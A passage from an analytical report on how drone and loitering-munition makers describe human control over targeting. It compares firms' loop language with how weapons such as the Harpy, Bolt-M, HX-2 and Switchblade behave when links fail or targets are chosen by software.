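| Fortem (US), drone interceptors | 2024 | "our customers want a human in that loop" | None | Undark's *The Technology for Autonomous Weapons Exists. What Now?* (2024) |

Eight of the fifteen statements name a step. The sample is not representative, because six statements come from firms that answered PAX's questions, and those firms were presumably more willing than most to talk about human control.

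BAE, QinetiQ and Arquus, all stating company policy to outsiders, promise human control only over the use of force. Software may still pick the target and put it on the screen. WB Group, Elbit and AeroVironment, all describing a product, promise human control only over the choice of target, so the machine may still decide when to dive. DefendTex's statement and IAI's account of the Harop cover both steps and are the most informative in the table.

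Sikorsky's statement is easy to misread as a claim about weapons. The director of autonomy at the firm, which belongs to Lockheed Martin, was talking about a helicopter that can fly with or without a crew, and meant that the software would help pilots, not replace them. Lockheed Martin's own motto, "The Future of Autonomy Isn't Human-less. It's Human More", was even vaguer. Neither that motto nor "Human +", BAE's name for its approach, commits the firm to anything a buyer could check.

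None of the fifteen quotations gives the time an operator has to decide or mentions a broken radio link. DefendTex comes closest to addressing a broken link, since a drone that never strikes without confirmation presumably doesn't strike when confirmation can't reach it.

The two IAI entries are good evidence that loop language can be informative, because the labels match the hardware. IAI calls the Harpy "fully autonomous" and says the Harop has a human in the loop. The Harpy, which has flown in various versions since the 1990s, attacks radars. Its operator sets an area for it to search, and the drone picks out a radar by its signal and dives on it without direct supervision. The Harop carries a camera and a two-way data link, so its operator can look at a target before attacking it. If IAI used "human in the loop" purely to soothe critics, it would have had every reason to use it for the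 Harpy as well.

### Who the words are for

Buyers are the most obvious audience for firms' claims about human control. Fortem, a Utah company, makes drones that catch other drones in nets. Its co-founder Adam Robertson told Undark that customers want a human in the loop "without exception". In the demonstration Undark described, the interceptor needed no human input after someone authorized the hunt. Fortem's human in the loop therefore approves the start of a chase, and that seems to satisfy its customers. Robertson has a product to sell, so his statement is weak evidence of what armies in general want. Still, it suggests that firms use the phrase because it helps them sell, not only because campaigners have embarrassed them.

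According to a 2018 House of Lords committee report quoted by Bode and Watts, manufacturers may emphasize autonomy in their marketing but downplay it under scrutiny from bodies such as the United Nations. STM, for instance, dropped the word "autonomous" from its descriptions of the Kargu-2 drone after a UN report suggested that the drone had attacked people in Libya without supervision.

The Future of Life Institute's *AWS Guide for Diplomats* (2024) names Anduril, Norinco, STM, Elbit and Kalashnikov as manufacturers of weapons that select and attack targets "without human control", and refers readers to a database of such weapons. These firms have a clear interest in telling diplomats about the people who operate their weapons.

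Slijper reports that the main German industry association, the BDI, published a position paper in early 2019 urging its government to support a binding ban on systems that let a machine make the final decision to use a weapon against people. A ban would have little effect on firms that have no such weapon to sell, but the BDI's position is still a far more specific commitment than most firms offered PAX.

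Investors are a smaller but growing audience. Stop Killer Robots reports that 21 institutions, managing or advising on more than $157 billion in total, have signed a statement calling for treaty negotiations over the risks of autonomous weapons. That is a modest sum in global finance, but a firm that wants such institutions as shareholders has a reason to publish a policy. Listed firms also describe their products in annual reports and other filings. Where a filing and a brochure differ, the filing deserves more weight because investors can sue over misleading statements in it.

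A policy can work as an instruction to staff, which makes it worth more than the same sentence on a product page if someone enforces it. QinetiQ's ethics committee wrote the company's policy and the main board approved it, so an engineer ordered to build a weapon that fires by itself could point to a rule against it. Thales planned to train its developers in ethics. PAX wanted firms to go further and have an ethics committee assess every new project.

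The public mostly encounters these firms through broader advertising. Jester (2022), in *Accessible, transparent, progressive*, studied the Twitter feeds of Lockheed Martin, Raytheon and Northrop Grumman as part of a project that examined about 900 tweets. She argues that the firms present themselves as open by posting frequently, and that they draw attention away from the violence of their products by presenting themselves as drivers of human progress. She studies the industry's overall image rather than claims about human control, but "Human More" would fit in such a feed.

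A firm can address several audiences without contradicting itself. BAE boasted of "unparalleled autonomous solutions" on its research page and said on its policy page that humans must remain in control. Both statements can be true of a drone that flies and searches by itself but waits for permission to fire. Someone who read only one page would get a one-sided idea of such a drone.

### When firms exaggerate autonomy

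Defense firms have a motive to overstate how much their machines decide, though critics of loop language usually suspect them of hiding it. *Defining Autonomy*, published in 2026 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, reports that a single strike with a small piloted drone in Ukraine typically takes three to six people, including a pilot, someone to watch the sensors, an engineer to prepare the explosive and a commander to approve the attack. An army short of soldiers will pay for a drone that needs fewer of them, so calling a drone "autonomous" helps sell it.

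Some firms have used the word "autonomous" very freely. Slijper found that Northrop Grumman seemed to apply it to everything uncrewed, and that some manufacturers used it where "automated" would have been more accurate. The American boatbuilder Swiftships described its Anaconda, which can carry up to five weapon systems, as a "completely autonomous watercraft", although the firm only hoped it would become one.

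Elbit called its SkyStriker loitering munition "fully autonomous" in the same sentence that said it strikes targets designated by an operator, which would make it semi-autonomous in the Pentagon's terms. WB Group likewise advertised a "fully autonomous attack mode" for the Warmate, another loitering munition. In that mode, the drone uses video to follow a target that someone has already selected. Both companies used "fully autonomous" to describe steering. Horowitz has said that companies promote autonomous features in loitering munitions that often amount to flight corrections on the way to a target a human identified. Bode and Watts quote this remark as a warning about their own sources.

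Vendors call some weapons "autonomous" even though an operator chooses the target, so brochures are an unreliable guide to how much a weapon does without an operator. A campaigner who counts every weapon described as "autonomous" will include many of these. The Future of Life Institute's list may have this problem if it includes Elbit because of the SkyStriker, though Elbit makes other weapons too. It would also be a mistake to dismiss all such claims as salesmanship, because IAI's "fully autonomous" accurately describes how a Harpy picks which radar to attack.

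### The V2U and end-to-end autonomy

Researchers at CSIS believe that exaggerated claims of autonomy are common across the industry. Despite the "marketing noise", they write, nobody has yet fielded true end-to-end autonomy "at the edge", meaning on board the drone. To meet their high standard, a drone given a goal by an operator would have to plan its own route, navigate without GPS, find and identify a target, and choose how to strike it. Most of today's drones still depend on a continuous link to a person for flying, navigating, identifying targets and firing.

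Narrower functions are already routine in Ukraine. According to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a drone's software can recognize equipment and lock on to a target up to 2 km away. At 100 km/h, a drone would cover that distance in a little over a minute. That is a long time to fly without a pilot under radio jamming, but it is a small part of a mission, and a person may still have chosen the target beforehand.

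In the same passage, the CSIS researchers say that Russia has come closest to end-to-end autonomy with a drone called the V2U, which they describe as "fully autonomous". Later they write that Russia "is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine". These claims are hard to reconcile with the statement that no one has fielded true autonomy. They also support the researchers' argument that the United States should start experimenting with autonomous weapons now, because a Russian lead makes that more urgent. The researchers don't describe a specific strike in which a V2U chose its own target, so their account can't show how autonomous the drone is in practice.

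The two statements are compatible if "fully autonomous" means something less than "end-to-end". A drone could find and attack a vehicle by itself after people had planned its route and chosen its type of target. It would fail CSIS's test but still count as an autonomous weapon under Directive 3000.09. The same is true of the Harpy, because its operator chooses the search area but no one approves the particular radar it destroys. A vendor could therefore repeat the CSIS finding that nobody has fielded true autonomy while selling a weapon that picks its own targets.

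## Which decisions the operator keeps, and what happens when the radio link fails

Some vendors list the operator's decisions instead of naming a loop. In October 2024, Anduril launched the Bolt-M, an attack drone that a soldier can carry in a backpack. In the press release, reprinted as Joint Forces News' *Anduril Unveils Bolt and Bolt-M AAV Family* (2024), Anduril promised to leave operators just four decisions: where the drone looks, what it follows, how it engages and when it strikes. Dan Leighton, who runs the firm's precision-strike business, repeated the list in TWZ's *Inside Anduril’s Bolt-M Kamikaze Drone Program* (2026), an interview that followed a US Marine Corps order for more than 600 of the drones.

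The list is more useful than "human in the loop" because it specifies that a person chooses the target and decides when to strike. But it ends with the strike order. The drone still has to reach its target after that, possibly without a working radio link, and the list doesn't specify whether anyone can call it back.

### A Bolt-M strike, step by step

Anduril's release and an earlier article, TWZ's *Bolt-M Aims To Make Kamikaze Drone Attacks More User Friendly, Effective*, describe roughly this division of work:

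| Decision | What the operator does | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| Where to look | Sets waypoints on a touchscreen and can change them in flight | Flies the route |
| What to follow | Draws a box around an object in the camera picture | Tracks the object as it moves, even when something hides it |
| How to engage | Sets the following distance, the angle of attack and the fuzing | Holds that distance and prepares the approach |
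| When to strike | Gives the order | Dives and corrects its course until impact or detonation |

Anduril demonstrated the last three steps in a video. According to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Anduril Unveils Bolt ISR Drone and Loitering Munition*, the operators told a Bolt-M to follow a moving truck, then ordered an attack and specified its direction, angle and altitude. The drone dived at roughly 80 degrees and exploded above the truck.

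Anduril calls the tracking "target agnostic". The software can follow whatever is in the box without recognizing it as a truck or a soldier, so the operator has to know what the object is. If a more urgent threat appears, the operator can draw a new box around it.

It is less clear who first marks an object as a possible target. The operator does so when they spot something in the picture and draw a box around it. But the *Directory of U.S. Military Rockets and Missiles*, a reference site, lists automatic target detection among the features of the Bolt-M's control software. Anduril's release also mentions automating the flying needed to "find" targets, and describes strikes on targets that someone or something has already "identified in Lattice", Anduril's control software, which pools data from many drones and sensors. In January 2026 the firm promoted pairing the Bolt-M with a separate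 reconnaissance drone, the Ghost-X, which "hunts" while the Bolt-M strikes. The operator may therefore be choosing among objects that software or another drone found first, and the four decisions don't show how those objects got onto the screen.

The operator can call off the attack at any point before ordering the strike. Leighton told TWZ that if a vehicle turns out to be civilian, or drives off in another direction, the operator can fly the drone back, disarm it and put it away. He also argued that automating the flying improves decisions because it gives the operator more time to examine the target. This is plausible, since the pilot of an ordinary first-person-view (FPV) drone, who steers by watching its camera feed, has to fly and identify targets at the same time. But Leighton gave no figures for how often either kind of operator picks the wrong target.

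### How terminal guidance works

Terminal guidance is onboard steering in the last phase of flight. With a camera-guided drone, it usually begins with a lock, in which the operator marks an object and the software stores its appearance as a pattern of light and dark or of heat.

The software then searches each new camera frame, near where the object should have moved, for the area that best matches the stored pattern. It keeps updating the pattern because a truck appears to grow and turn as the drone gets closer. The truck's position in the frame gives the drone a direction to steer. If that direction stays constant while the distance shrinks, the drone and the truck are on a collision course. If it drifts, the drone turns to cancel the drift.

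None of these steps needs a radio, because the camera, computer and motors are all on the drone. If the link fails during the dive, the operator's screen may go blank while the attack continues. Anduril advertises that the Bolt-M can "maintain terminal guidance even if connectivity is lost with the operator". Unlike the Walleye's pilot, who had to lock the camera before release, a Bolt-M operator can wait until the drone is near the target and choose from a live picture.

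TWZ gives two practical reasons for building drones this way. Hills and buildings block the signal as a drone descends, so the link tends to fail just when a remote pilot needs it most. Many vehicles also carry short-range jammers. An engineer could program the drone to break off whenever it lost contact, which would preserve the operator's veto, but then any vehicle with a good enough jammer would be safe from it. For a military buyer, continuing the attack is the obvious setting, though it means the operator can't abort once the link is lost.

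### When the last chance to abort passes

Suppose an operator orders a strike on a truck, and the drone flies toward it at 30 meters a second. If the drone needs two seconds to turn away and the link holds, the operator can abort the strike until the drone is 60 meters from the truck. If the link fails 900 meters out, the drone keeps flying, and nobody can abort the strike for the last 30 seconds before impact, rather than the last two.

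In those 30 seconds, someone walking at 1.5 meters a second covers 45 meters, enough to come out of a house and reach the truck. A car at 50 km/h covers more than 400 meters. If the target is driving away, the wait gets longer because the drone closes the gap more slowly. A truck moving away at 15 meters a second would double the wait to 60 seconds.

The same calculation works for real drones. Aviation Today reported that the Bolt-M flies at around 60 mph. AeroVironment's product page, *Switchblade 600*, lists the weapon's sprint speed as 185 km/h. Calibre Defence's *HX-2 strike drone in test with France, Germany and the UK* gives the HX-2's speed as up to 220 km/h in its final approach. The last column uses 2 km, the distance at which CSIS researchers found that drones in Ukraine can lock on to a target.

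| Drone | Speed | Time beyond recall, link lost at 900 m | Time beyond recall, link lost at 2 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bolt-M | 27 m/s | 34 seconds | 75 seconds |
| Switchblade 600 | 51 m/s | 18 seconds | 39 seconds |
| HX-2 | 61 m/s | 15 seconds | 33 seconds |

These figures assume a stationary target and a drone already committed to the attack. Over the same distance, a faster drone spends less time in flight when it can't be recalled, but an operator with a working link also has less time to notice a problem.

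Jamming makes the operator's last chance to abort come earlier, because the drone is flying toward the jammer and away from its operator. In open air, a radio signal weakens with the square of the distance. A drone 10 km from its operator and 900 meters from a jammer is about 11 times closer to the jammer, so if both transmit with equal power, the jamming arrives about 120 times stronger than the operator's commands. At 450 meters from the jammer, it is roughly four times stronger again. Radios that hop between frequencies can overcome some of this disadvantage, but the disadvantage grows as the drone approaches the jammer.

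A jammer also interferes with receivers, and the receiver near the target is the one on the drone. If the system sends video over a separate channel, the operator might see a clear picture throughout the dive while the drone can't receive an abort command.

It isn't certain that a Bolt-M operator can cancel a dive. Anduril's release doesn't mention any way to do so after the strike order. TWZ wrote that the operator can intervene "at least till the attack order is finalized", which suggests that control may end there. If it does, jamming during the dive doesn't reduce the operator's control, because the operator gave up the last veto by ordering the strike. If the operator can cancel a dive, that veto is lost when the link fails.

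The case is different when the link fails before the strike order. Leighton told TWZ that autonomy helps "bridge comms gaps" while leaving a human in the loop for "the key critical choices". This most naturally means that a Bolt-M that loses contact while following a truck may keep following it but won't attack. Anduril's release doesn't confirm this, and a buyer would want it in writing.

### The Switchblade 600's wave-off

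AeroVironment is more explicit about aborting. Its Switchblade drones have a patented "wave-off" feature that, according to ASDNews' *AeroVironment Introduces Family of Loitering Missile Systems* (2020), lets operators "abort the mission at any time" if they see non-combatants near the target. They can then attack the same target again or choose another. Defense Advancement's *AeroVironment Unveils New Loitering Missile System* adds that the drone has a "required man-in-the-loop arming sequence", so a person has to act before the weapon can strike. New Atlas, a technology site, was more cautious about the timing, writing that the operator could cancel within seconds of reaching the target.

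The operator can wave off a strike "at any time" only while the radio link works. Just Security reports that earlier versions of the Switchblade 600 could pursue a selected target after losing their data connection. Operators still did most of the flying and handed over control only for the final dive. If the link fails during that dive, the drone can keep pursuing the target, but the operator can no longer wave it off.

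AeroVironment addresses link failure with a radio that is harder to jam. *Switchblade 600 Block 2*, the product page for the company's newest model, promises that operators can "confidently control and engage targets" despite jamming or degraded communications. A better radio makes operators less likely to lose the ability to wave off a strike, but the page doesn't explain what the drone does if the radio fails.

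With the new model, software may also notice a target before the operator does. AeroVironment describes the basic Switchblade 600 as sending video to the operator for identification, while the Block 2 "autonomously detects and classifies" objects. The web page includes people among those objects, but AeroVironment's data sheet, *Switchblade 600 Block 2* (2025), names only vehicles, aircraft and vessels. The web page calls the same function both "automatic" and "aided" target recognition. "Aided" suggests that the software only helps an operator decide, but the page also credits the electronics with letting the munition "detect, classify, and engage" targets. The data sheet lists "Tap-to-Target" guidance, which suggests that an operator still picks the target on a tablet.

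Most of this evidence comes from AeroVironment, directly or through trade sites that repeated its announcements. It is still good evidence that the wave-off exists, since armies have used Switchblades for years and would have noticed if the feature were missing. The evidence is much weaker on how often the wave-off works under jamming, because the sources include no test results for that.

### What the HX-2 does without a link

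Helsing's promises about the HX-2 are harder to reconcile. In Defence Industry Europe's *Helsing involved in British Army’s ASGARD project*, the firm repeats its promise of an operator "in or on the loop" and claims that onboard AI makes the drone "immune" to electronic warfare. Navy Leaders' *Helsing Launches HX-2 Strike Drone From Littoral Boat For First Time* reports that the drone can recognize, re-identify and engage targets after jamming has cut off its operator, and that a human stays in the loop for all strike decisions. Both can be true if the operator confirms the target before the link fails, but not if the drone finds its target afterward.

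Calibre Defence's account of a Helsing media day in July 2025 clears up some of this by distinguishing terminal tracking, which lets the drone hit its target after the link fails, from automatic target recognition, which finds and classifies objects. According to the article, Helsing could technically let the AI decide to attack as well, but leaves that decision to people for ethical reasons and because Western armed forces demand it. On this account, a drone that loses its link after the operator's confirmation still attacks. It should not attack if the link fails before confirmation, although the article does not state this.

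The best evidence of how soldiers use the HX-2 comes from DW's *AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line* (2026), for which a reporter joined a Ukrainian crew near Pokrovsk. The crew's commander, call sign Black, said the drone can identify targets by itself and flies on autonomously once the pilot confirms the target the AI has selected. This matches the procedure Helsing's co-chief executive described to journalists, and Black isn't selling the drone. But the crew had to abort the one flight the reporter attended because clouds made navigation difficult. The crew later hit a truck and showed the video.

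Black contradicted Helsing on jamming, saying that the HX-2, like most drones, is vulnerable to electronic warfare. He also said it can't tell whether a target has already been destroyed, so the person confirming the target has to notice if the tank on the screen is a wreck.

DW's account also differs from Helsing's prediction. Janes reported that the firm's sales chief, Simon Brünjes, said Ukraine would not use automatic target recognition, to avoid hitting civilian sites such as kindergartens. Black's crew was apparently using it, with a pilot checking the result. Ukraine may have changed its policy, or Brünjes may have meant recognition without a pilot's check.

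It is also unclear how many HX-2s had these functions. According to a German defense ministry presentation from November 2025, described in the Kyiv Post's summary of a Bloomberg investigation, Helsing's drones for Ukraine lacked the AI components for terminal guidance, midcourse guidance and visual target acquisition. Helsing said it did not know of the presentation and rejected many of Bloomberg's findings. A ministry spokeswoman said the ministry's leadership had not reviewed or approved the presentation. Militarnyi's *WELT*, which covers a separate investigation by the German newspaper, reported five hits in 14 attempts in Ukraine and listed unstable video and limited target acquisition among the causes of the misses. In a statement quoted by Chomsky in *Helsing challenges Bloomberg claims, says Ukraine expanding HX-2 orders*, Helsing claimed hit rates at or close to 100% in military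 tests in Germany, Britain and Kenya.

The reports about missing components are secondhand, and Helsing disputes them. If they are right, an early HX-2 that lost its radio link would probably have missed its target because it had no terminal guidance. Critics of autonomous weapons usually worry about the opposite problem, that a drone will continue an attack nobody can stop.

### Operation Spiderweb

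On June 1, 2025, Ukraine's security service, the SBU, launched 117 small drones from trucks parked near Russian air bases and attacked the bombers on the airfields. The SBU reported in *SSU releases unique footage of special operation ‘Spider Web’* that some of the drones lost their signal and switched to AI, following a pre-planned route, and that their warheads went off automatically when they reached a specific target.

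Most of the evidence suggests that people, rather than the drones, chose which bombers to destroy. According to the Ukrainian news agency UNN, SBU head Vasyl Maliuk told an interviewer that his staff had assigned each operator a particular aircraft. The operators also had terrain models showing the route and nearby buildings. In the Security Service of Ukraine's *‘Spider Web’ is the result of a unique symbiosis*, Maliuk said that the drones carried several types of communication and that the service's best drone operators carried out the plan. In *Operation Spiderweb* (2025), Janes found signs in the released footage that the drones could fly between waypoints by themselves, and judged that operators "likely assumed manual control" near the targets.

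The drones in Ukraine's Operation Spider's Web used ArduPilot, a free autopilot popular with hobbyists. It let them continue on their paths when pilots temporarily lost signal, according to Chatham House's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025). Following waypoints doesn't require AI in the usual sense, and neither does detonating a warhead on contact, which needs only a fuze.

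Analysts disagree about how much more the drones could do. Just Security writes that they could identify and prioritize targets with onboard computer vision, although operators selected the final target groups. CSIS's *How Ukraine’s Operation “Spider’s Web” Redefines Asymmetric Warfare* says AI probably helped with aiming, since Ukrainian teams had reportedly studied the same types of bomber in museums to find their weak points and may have trained software on them. But it notes that nobody has publicly confirmed an autonomous strike.

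The video doesn't show whether operators steered the drones throughout their final approach. According to The Insider's *Security Service of Ukraine releases drone footage from Operation Spiderweb*, the picture cuts out as the drones approach aircraft at two of the bases, but continues until the drones land at the other two. A lost link, an explosion and an edit would look much the same. Where the picture continued, an operator could have steered all the way down.

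The SBU knows the most about the operation, but it had every reason to make the results sound impressive. It counted 41 aircraft hit. Janes compared the footage with satellite images and confirmed 12 destroyed and two damaged, with eight more possibly damaged. The claim about AI deserves similar caution, because the evidence supports little more than that some drones followed a planned route after losing signal.

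Parked bombers are also an unusually easy case. They stay still, they look nothing like civilian vehicles, and few bystanders are nearby. Losing the chance to abort matters less on a military airfield than on a public road, so Spiderweb is a poor guide to what would happen if a Bolt-M lost its link above a town.

### Whether the target is still a human choice

A manufacturer can answer that the operator still chose the truck as the target, and that the drone only carries out that decision after the link drops. Older guided missiles do the same, and US policy counts even fire-and-forget missiles as semi-autonomous if a person selected the target. An artillery shell fired at a target 20 km away is in the air for about a minute, and nobody can recall it either.

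This is a good answer, since a drone with a single approved target has little discretion. Its operator may also have studied the truck on live video shortly before the strike, and so had a far better view than an artillery crew or a pilot firing a long-range missile. The alternative is also dangerous, because a hand-flown drone that loses its signal in a dive still carries explosives and may come down on whatever is underneath.

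But choosing the target is only one of the decisions that matter. AeroVironment advertises its wave-off, which lets the operator abort an attack, as a safeguard in case non-combatants come near a target after the operator has chosen it. A vendor that advertises this ability should also disclose that the operator can lose it when the radio link fails. Artillery buyers know that a shell can't be recalled, but a buyer who reads "abort at any time" may well expect that the drone can be.

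The answer also holds only if the drone hits the object the operator picked. Suppose an operator draws a box around a military truck, orders the strike and loses the link at 900 meters. The truck drives under some trees and comes out next to a civilian truck of the same size and color. The tracker locks on to the civilian truck, and the drone destroys it. If the link had still worked, the operator might have seen the box jump and called off the attack.

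Older weapons can also switch targets by accident. When a heat-seeking missile follows a flare instead of the target its pilot chose, most people would call that a malfunction, not a decision by the missile. The same description fits a drone whose tracker accidentally slips from one truck to another.

It fits less well when engineers design the drone to find a target again after losing it. Anduril says the Bolt-M can keep tracking a target that passes out of view, so its software must have some way to recognize a truck that reappears as the same one. Helsing is considering a similar capability for the attack itself. According to UAS Vision, an HX-2 would currently miss if the crew of a moving vehicle hid behind smoke, but a future version could wait for the smoke to clear and attack again. By then another vehicle might be in the same place. If the link were also down, the software would have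 to identify the right vehicle without an operator.

If the software accepts only a close match to the original truck, it is still attempting to carry out the operator's choice, and it will sometimes stop because it finds no match. If it accepts any truck of the same type, it is close to a weapon that searches for its own targets.

Some firms want drones to switch deliberately from one tracked object to another. In a sponsored article on Breaking Defense (2026), the American firm Palladyne AI describes a drone that is following a car when a person gets out. If the person meets certain criteria, the drone can follow them instead. Palladyne stresses that the drone has only changed what it watches, and that a human still makes the "go/no-go decision" about using force. That human decision is a reasonable safeguard while the operator is in contact and hasn't yet ordered a strike. If the drone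 could still switch after the operator had ordered a strike and the link had failed, it would be choosing whom to attack.

A buyer needs to know what the drone does if it loses both its link and its target. It could fly on to the target's last known position, break off, or search again. The first two keep the choice of target with the operator, although flying on may still hit a bystander. If the drone searches again, the buyer also needs to know how closely the new object has to match the original target and how often the software matches the wrong one. Neither Anduril's launch release nor AeroVironment's product pages include this information.

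## How one human approval can cover many possible targets

Some weapons are designed to search for their own targets. A person approves a description, such as "tanks in this valley", and the weapon looks for something that fits it. Its vendor can accurately say that a human approved the strike, and so can the vendor of a drone whose operator marked a single truck on a screen.

"A human approved the strike" could refer to an approval to attack:

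- one tank that the operator can see on the screen
- a column of ten tanks that a scout has reported on a particular road
- any tank between two villages until noon
- any armored vehicle the drone finds before its battery runs out

When the commander approves an attack on the single tank, the machine only has to steer. When the approval covers the column, the machine may also choose which tank to hit. Under the two broader approvals, it may strike a vehicle that nobody knew about when the commander gave the order.

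The Pentagon's semi-autonomous category covers weapons used against a single tank or a column of tanks, which counts as a "specific target group". Directive 3000.09 describes such a group as a "discrete group of potential targets", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks or a particular flotilla of enemy vessels. Noah Tan suggests in a Just Security article that the repeated word "particular" could rule out classes as broad as "any armored vehicle" or "any hostile soldier", but he notes that the Pentagon hasn't made clear how tightly bounded a group must be.

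An order to attack "any tank between two villages until noon" is harder to classify because it sets firm limits, but nobody has picked out the tanks within them. It seems closer to an instruction for an autonomous weapon, though a vendor could argue that the limits make the tanks a discrete group.

### How the number of possible targets grows

Machine discretion grows with the breadth of the approved class, the size of the search area and the length of the search. A simple model shows how they combine. Suppose a drone searches a stretch of road on which all traffic moves in one direction at the same speed. It can choose among the vehicles already on the stretch and those that arrive before the search ends. If *q* vehicles of the approved type pass each hour, the stretch is *L* kilometers long, traffic moves at *v* kilometers an hour and the search lasts *T* hours, the number of possible targets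 is:

N = q × (L/v + T)

The table assumes traffic at 30 km/h. Each hour, 60 large vehicles pass, of which 12 are military, including three tanks.

| Limits on the search | Tanks only | Any military vehicle | Any large vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 km of road, 10 minutes | 1 | 4 | 20 |
| 25 km of road, 10 minutes | 3 | 12 | 60 |
| 5 km of road, 50 minutes | 3 | 12 | 60 |
| 25 km of road, 50 minutes | 5 | 20 | 100 |

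A drone with one warhead will hit at most one of these vehicles, but the person who approved the search can't know which. Broadening the class from tanks to any large vehicle multiplies the possible targets by 20 and adds civilian trucks. Widening the search matters more on open ground than on a road, because doubling the radius of a search circle quadruples the area inside it.

In practice, the approval also covers anything the software mistakes for the approved class of target. In the example, 48 civilian trucks pass every hour. If the software correctly recognized every tank but mistook one truck in 16 for a tank, it would report three real tanks and three trucks an hour. On a quieter front with one tank an hour and the same civilian traffic, three out of four reported "tanks" would be trucks. A buyer can therefore learn little about a strike from a test-range accuracy figure without also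 knowing how common the real targets and their lookalikes are.

### The Harpy, the Harop and Brimstone

Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) advertises its radar-hunting Harpy as a "Fire and Forget autonomous weapon", but says the Harop's operator uses the video image "to select a target, and to attack it". A Harpy's crew approves only a search area and the radio frequencies of the radars to attack. That approval can cover a large area, since the drone has a range of 200 km and can fly for nine hours, according to the catalogue by Watts and Bode. A human makes a decision before either drone strikes, but only the Harop's operator has to choose a particular object.

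Whether a person must choose the target depends largely on the weapon's sensor. In *Loitering Munitions (Explosive UAVs)*, a paper for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, Aviram (2025) explains that radar-homing seekers can detect, identify and lock on to a transmitter on their own. Camera seekers need a person to choose the target, and therefore a data link, until they lock on. Aviram expects this need to disappear once automatic target recognition becomes affordable and reliable. A drone's maker or buyer could still require an operator to choose the target.

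The Harpy has the advantage of a fairly narrow class of targets. Cars and houses don't transmit like an air-defense radar, so the drone is unlikely to confuse them with one. A mistake is more likely if a civilian radar nearby uses a similar frequency. A radar signal also carries no information about who is standing next to the antenna. A Harop operator might notice a school bus beside the radar and hold off, but the original Harpy has no camera.

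Radar crews can also switch off their transmitters to hide, so manufacturers have a reason to let the drone wait. Watts and Bode write that Taiwan's Chien Hsiang, a similar weapon, can reportedly break off an attack when the radar goes silent and resume circling. Officials at its developer say it can loiter over a distance of more than 500 km in case the signal returns. Waiting gives the drone another chance to hit the original radar, but other radars may come on in the meantime. A buyer should ask whether the drone waits for the original radar or will attack any matching one.

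With newer versions of the Harpy, an approval can also cover a fallback target. The crew can program the Harpy NG to attack a secondary target, or to ditch in a chosen area, if it can't find the target its operator designated. With the smaller Mini Harpy, the kind of approval depends on the sensor. According to a trade report that Watts and Bode quote, it can attack radars "fully autonomously" but uses human-in-the-loop guidance when it relies on its camera. "Human in the loop" would therefore describe only some Mini Harpy missions.

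An approval to fire Brimstone, an anti-armor missile made by the European firm MBDA, can also be broad or narrow. In the missile's radar-guided mode, an aircrew can assign it an area to search for armored vehicles. The seeker compares radar reflections with those expected from such vehicles, and the missile destroys itself if it finds no suitable target. MBDA later added laser guidance, which lets a person mark one particular vehicle. This is useful when civilians or friendly troops are close by.

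Brimstone's radar mode is usually described as "fire and forget", which means only that the crew has nothing left to do after launch. The phrase fits a missile launched at one known tank as well as one that searches an area for any tank. A Brimstone's flight is short, though, and it can't circle for hours as a Harpy can, so there is less time for new vehicles to enter the area or for the crew's information to go out of date.

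### The Swedish drone test

In September 2026, technology sites reported that a Swedish drone had chosen and bombed a target by itself. The test took place in January at a three-day event held by the arms maker BAE Systems Bofors in Karlskoga. The targeting software came from Scaleout Systems, which researchers from Uppsala University founded in 2018 to bring machine learning to civilian trucks. According to 24 Канал's *Шведський стартап розробив малу ШІ-модель для автономного розпізнавання й атаки цілей дронами* (2026), Scaleout is taking part in ALMA, a BAE project to build cheap autonomous attack drones.

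InternetUA's *Без втручання людей* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of TechRadar's article, describes the flight. The drone detected several objects on a snowy test range, rated an armored engineering vehicle as the most valuable, flew to it and dropped an explosive. People had defined the mission and its limits, and someone pressed a button to start it. A pilot with a continuous link to the drone stood by but did not need to step in.

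In Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026), the firm explains how its software picks a target:

1. A vision model looks for vehicles in the camera picture and classifies them. Scaleout lists missile launchers, command vehicles and radar vehicles as its target types.
2. The software estimates where each vehicle is from its apparent size, the known dimensions of that type and the drone's own position.
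3. It scores the vehicles by criteria that people can set for each mission, and selects the one with the highest score.
4. If the drone loses sight of that vehicle, it flies to the last known position and keeps looking. Once it finds the vehicle again, it steers toward it.

The ranking can change throughout the mission. If a higher-priority vehicle comes into view, the drone can react "without operator intervention". Whoever approves the mission is therefore approving a scoring rule as well as a list of vehicle types. A small change to the rule, such as giving more weight to command vehicles, could send the drone to a different vehicle on the same flight.

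Scaleout's account doesn't entirely match the press reports. It doesn't mention BAE, ALMA or an explosion, and it doesn't list an engineering vehicle among its target types. The vehicle may have stood in for a missile launcher, or Scaleout may have described a different flight at the same site. The account's opening scene also has "no network connection", while the press reports mention a continuous link. Both can be right if the link was there for safety and the software didn't rely on it.

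The labels also varied. Downing (2026), in *Autonomous strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*, wrote in the Tom's Hardware headline that the drones "require no human input". TechRadar's headline for *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) was more careful, adding that the drone had relied on a "human-drawn map". Scaleout said there was "no operator in the loop", which is accurate by the usual definition because nobody approved the particular vehicle. But a pilot was ready to take over, so the test had a human on the loop. Without that pilot, the human would have been out of the loop.

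In a summary of the ALMA demonstration on its home page, *Sovereign Edge AI Infrastructure*, Scaleout says that onboard logic "selects targets based on mission requirements". The summary uses "full autonomy" only for adjusting the flight path, although a heading further down the page applies the phrase to the firm's whole system. The summary therefore describes the more consequential function, target selection, in plainer words, which is the reverse of what critics of loop language might expect. Scaleout was open about the machine's choice of target and seems to have regarded it as a selling point. BAE's press release about the event, by contrast, did not mention the strike, according to InternetUA.

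The test shows that a small, inexpensive computer can find, rank and pursue vehicles on a range. It doesn't show how often the software would choose wrongly among civilian traffic, and Scaleout's account gives no classification error rate. The Harpy was already choosing and attacking radars without approval in the 1990s. A drone with an ordinary camera can now do something similar with vehicles, which are much harder to tell apart than radar signals.

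### When an approved formation scatters

Tan uses an example to test how long an approval lasts. Reconnaissance aircraft spot a particular formation of enemy tanks, and twenty minutes later a brigade launches a swarm of drones to destroy it. The order appears to meet the Pentagon's definition of a specific target group. But by the time the drones arrive, the tanks have split up to find cover. The question is whether the swarm may now hunt for them one by one.

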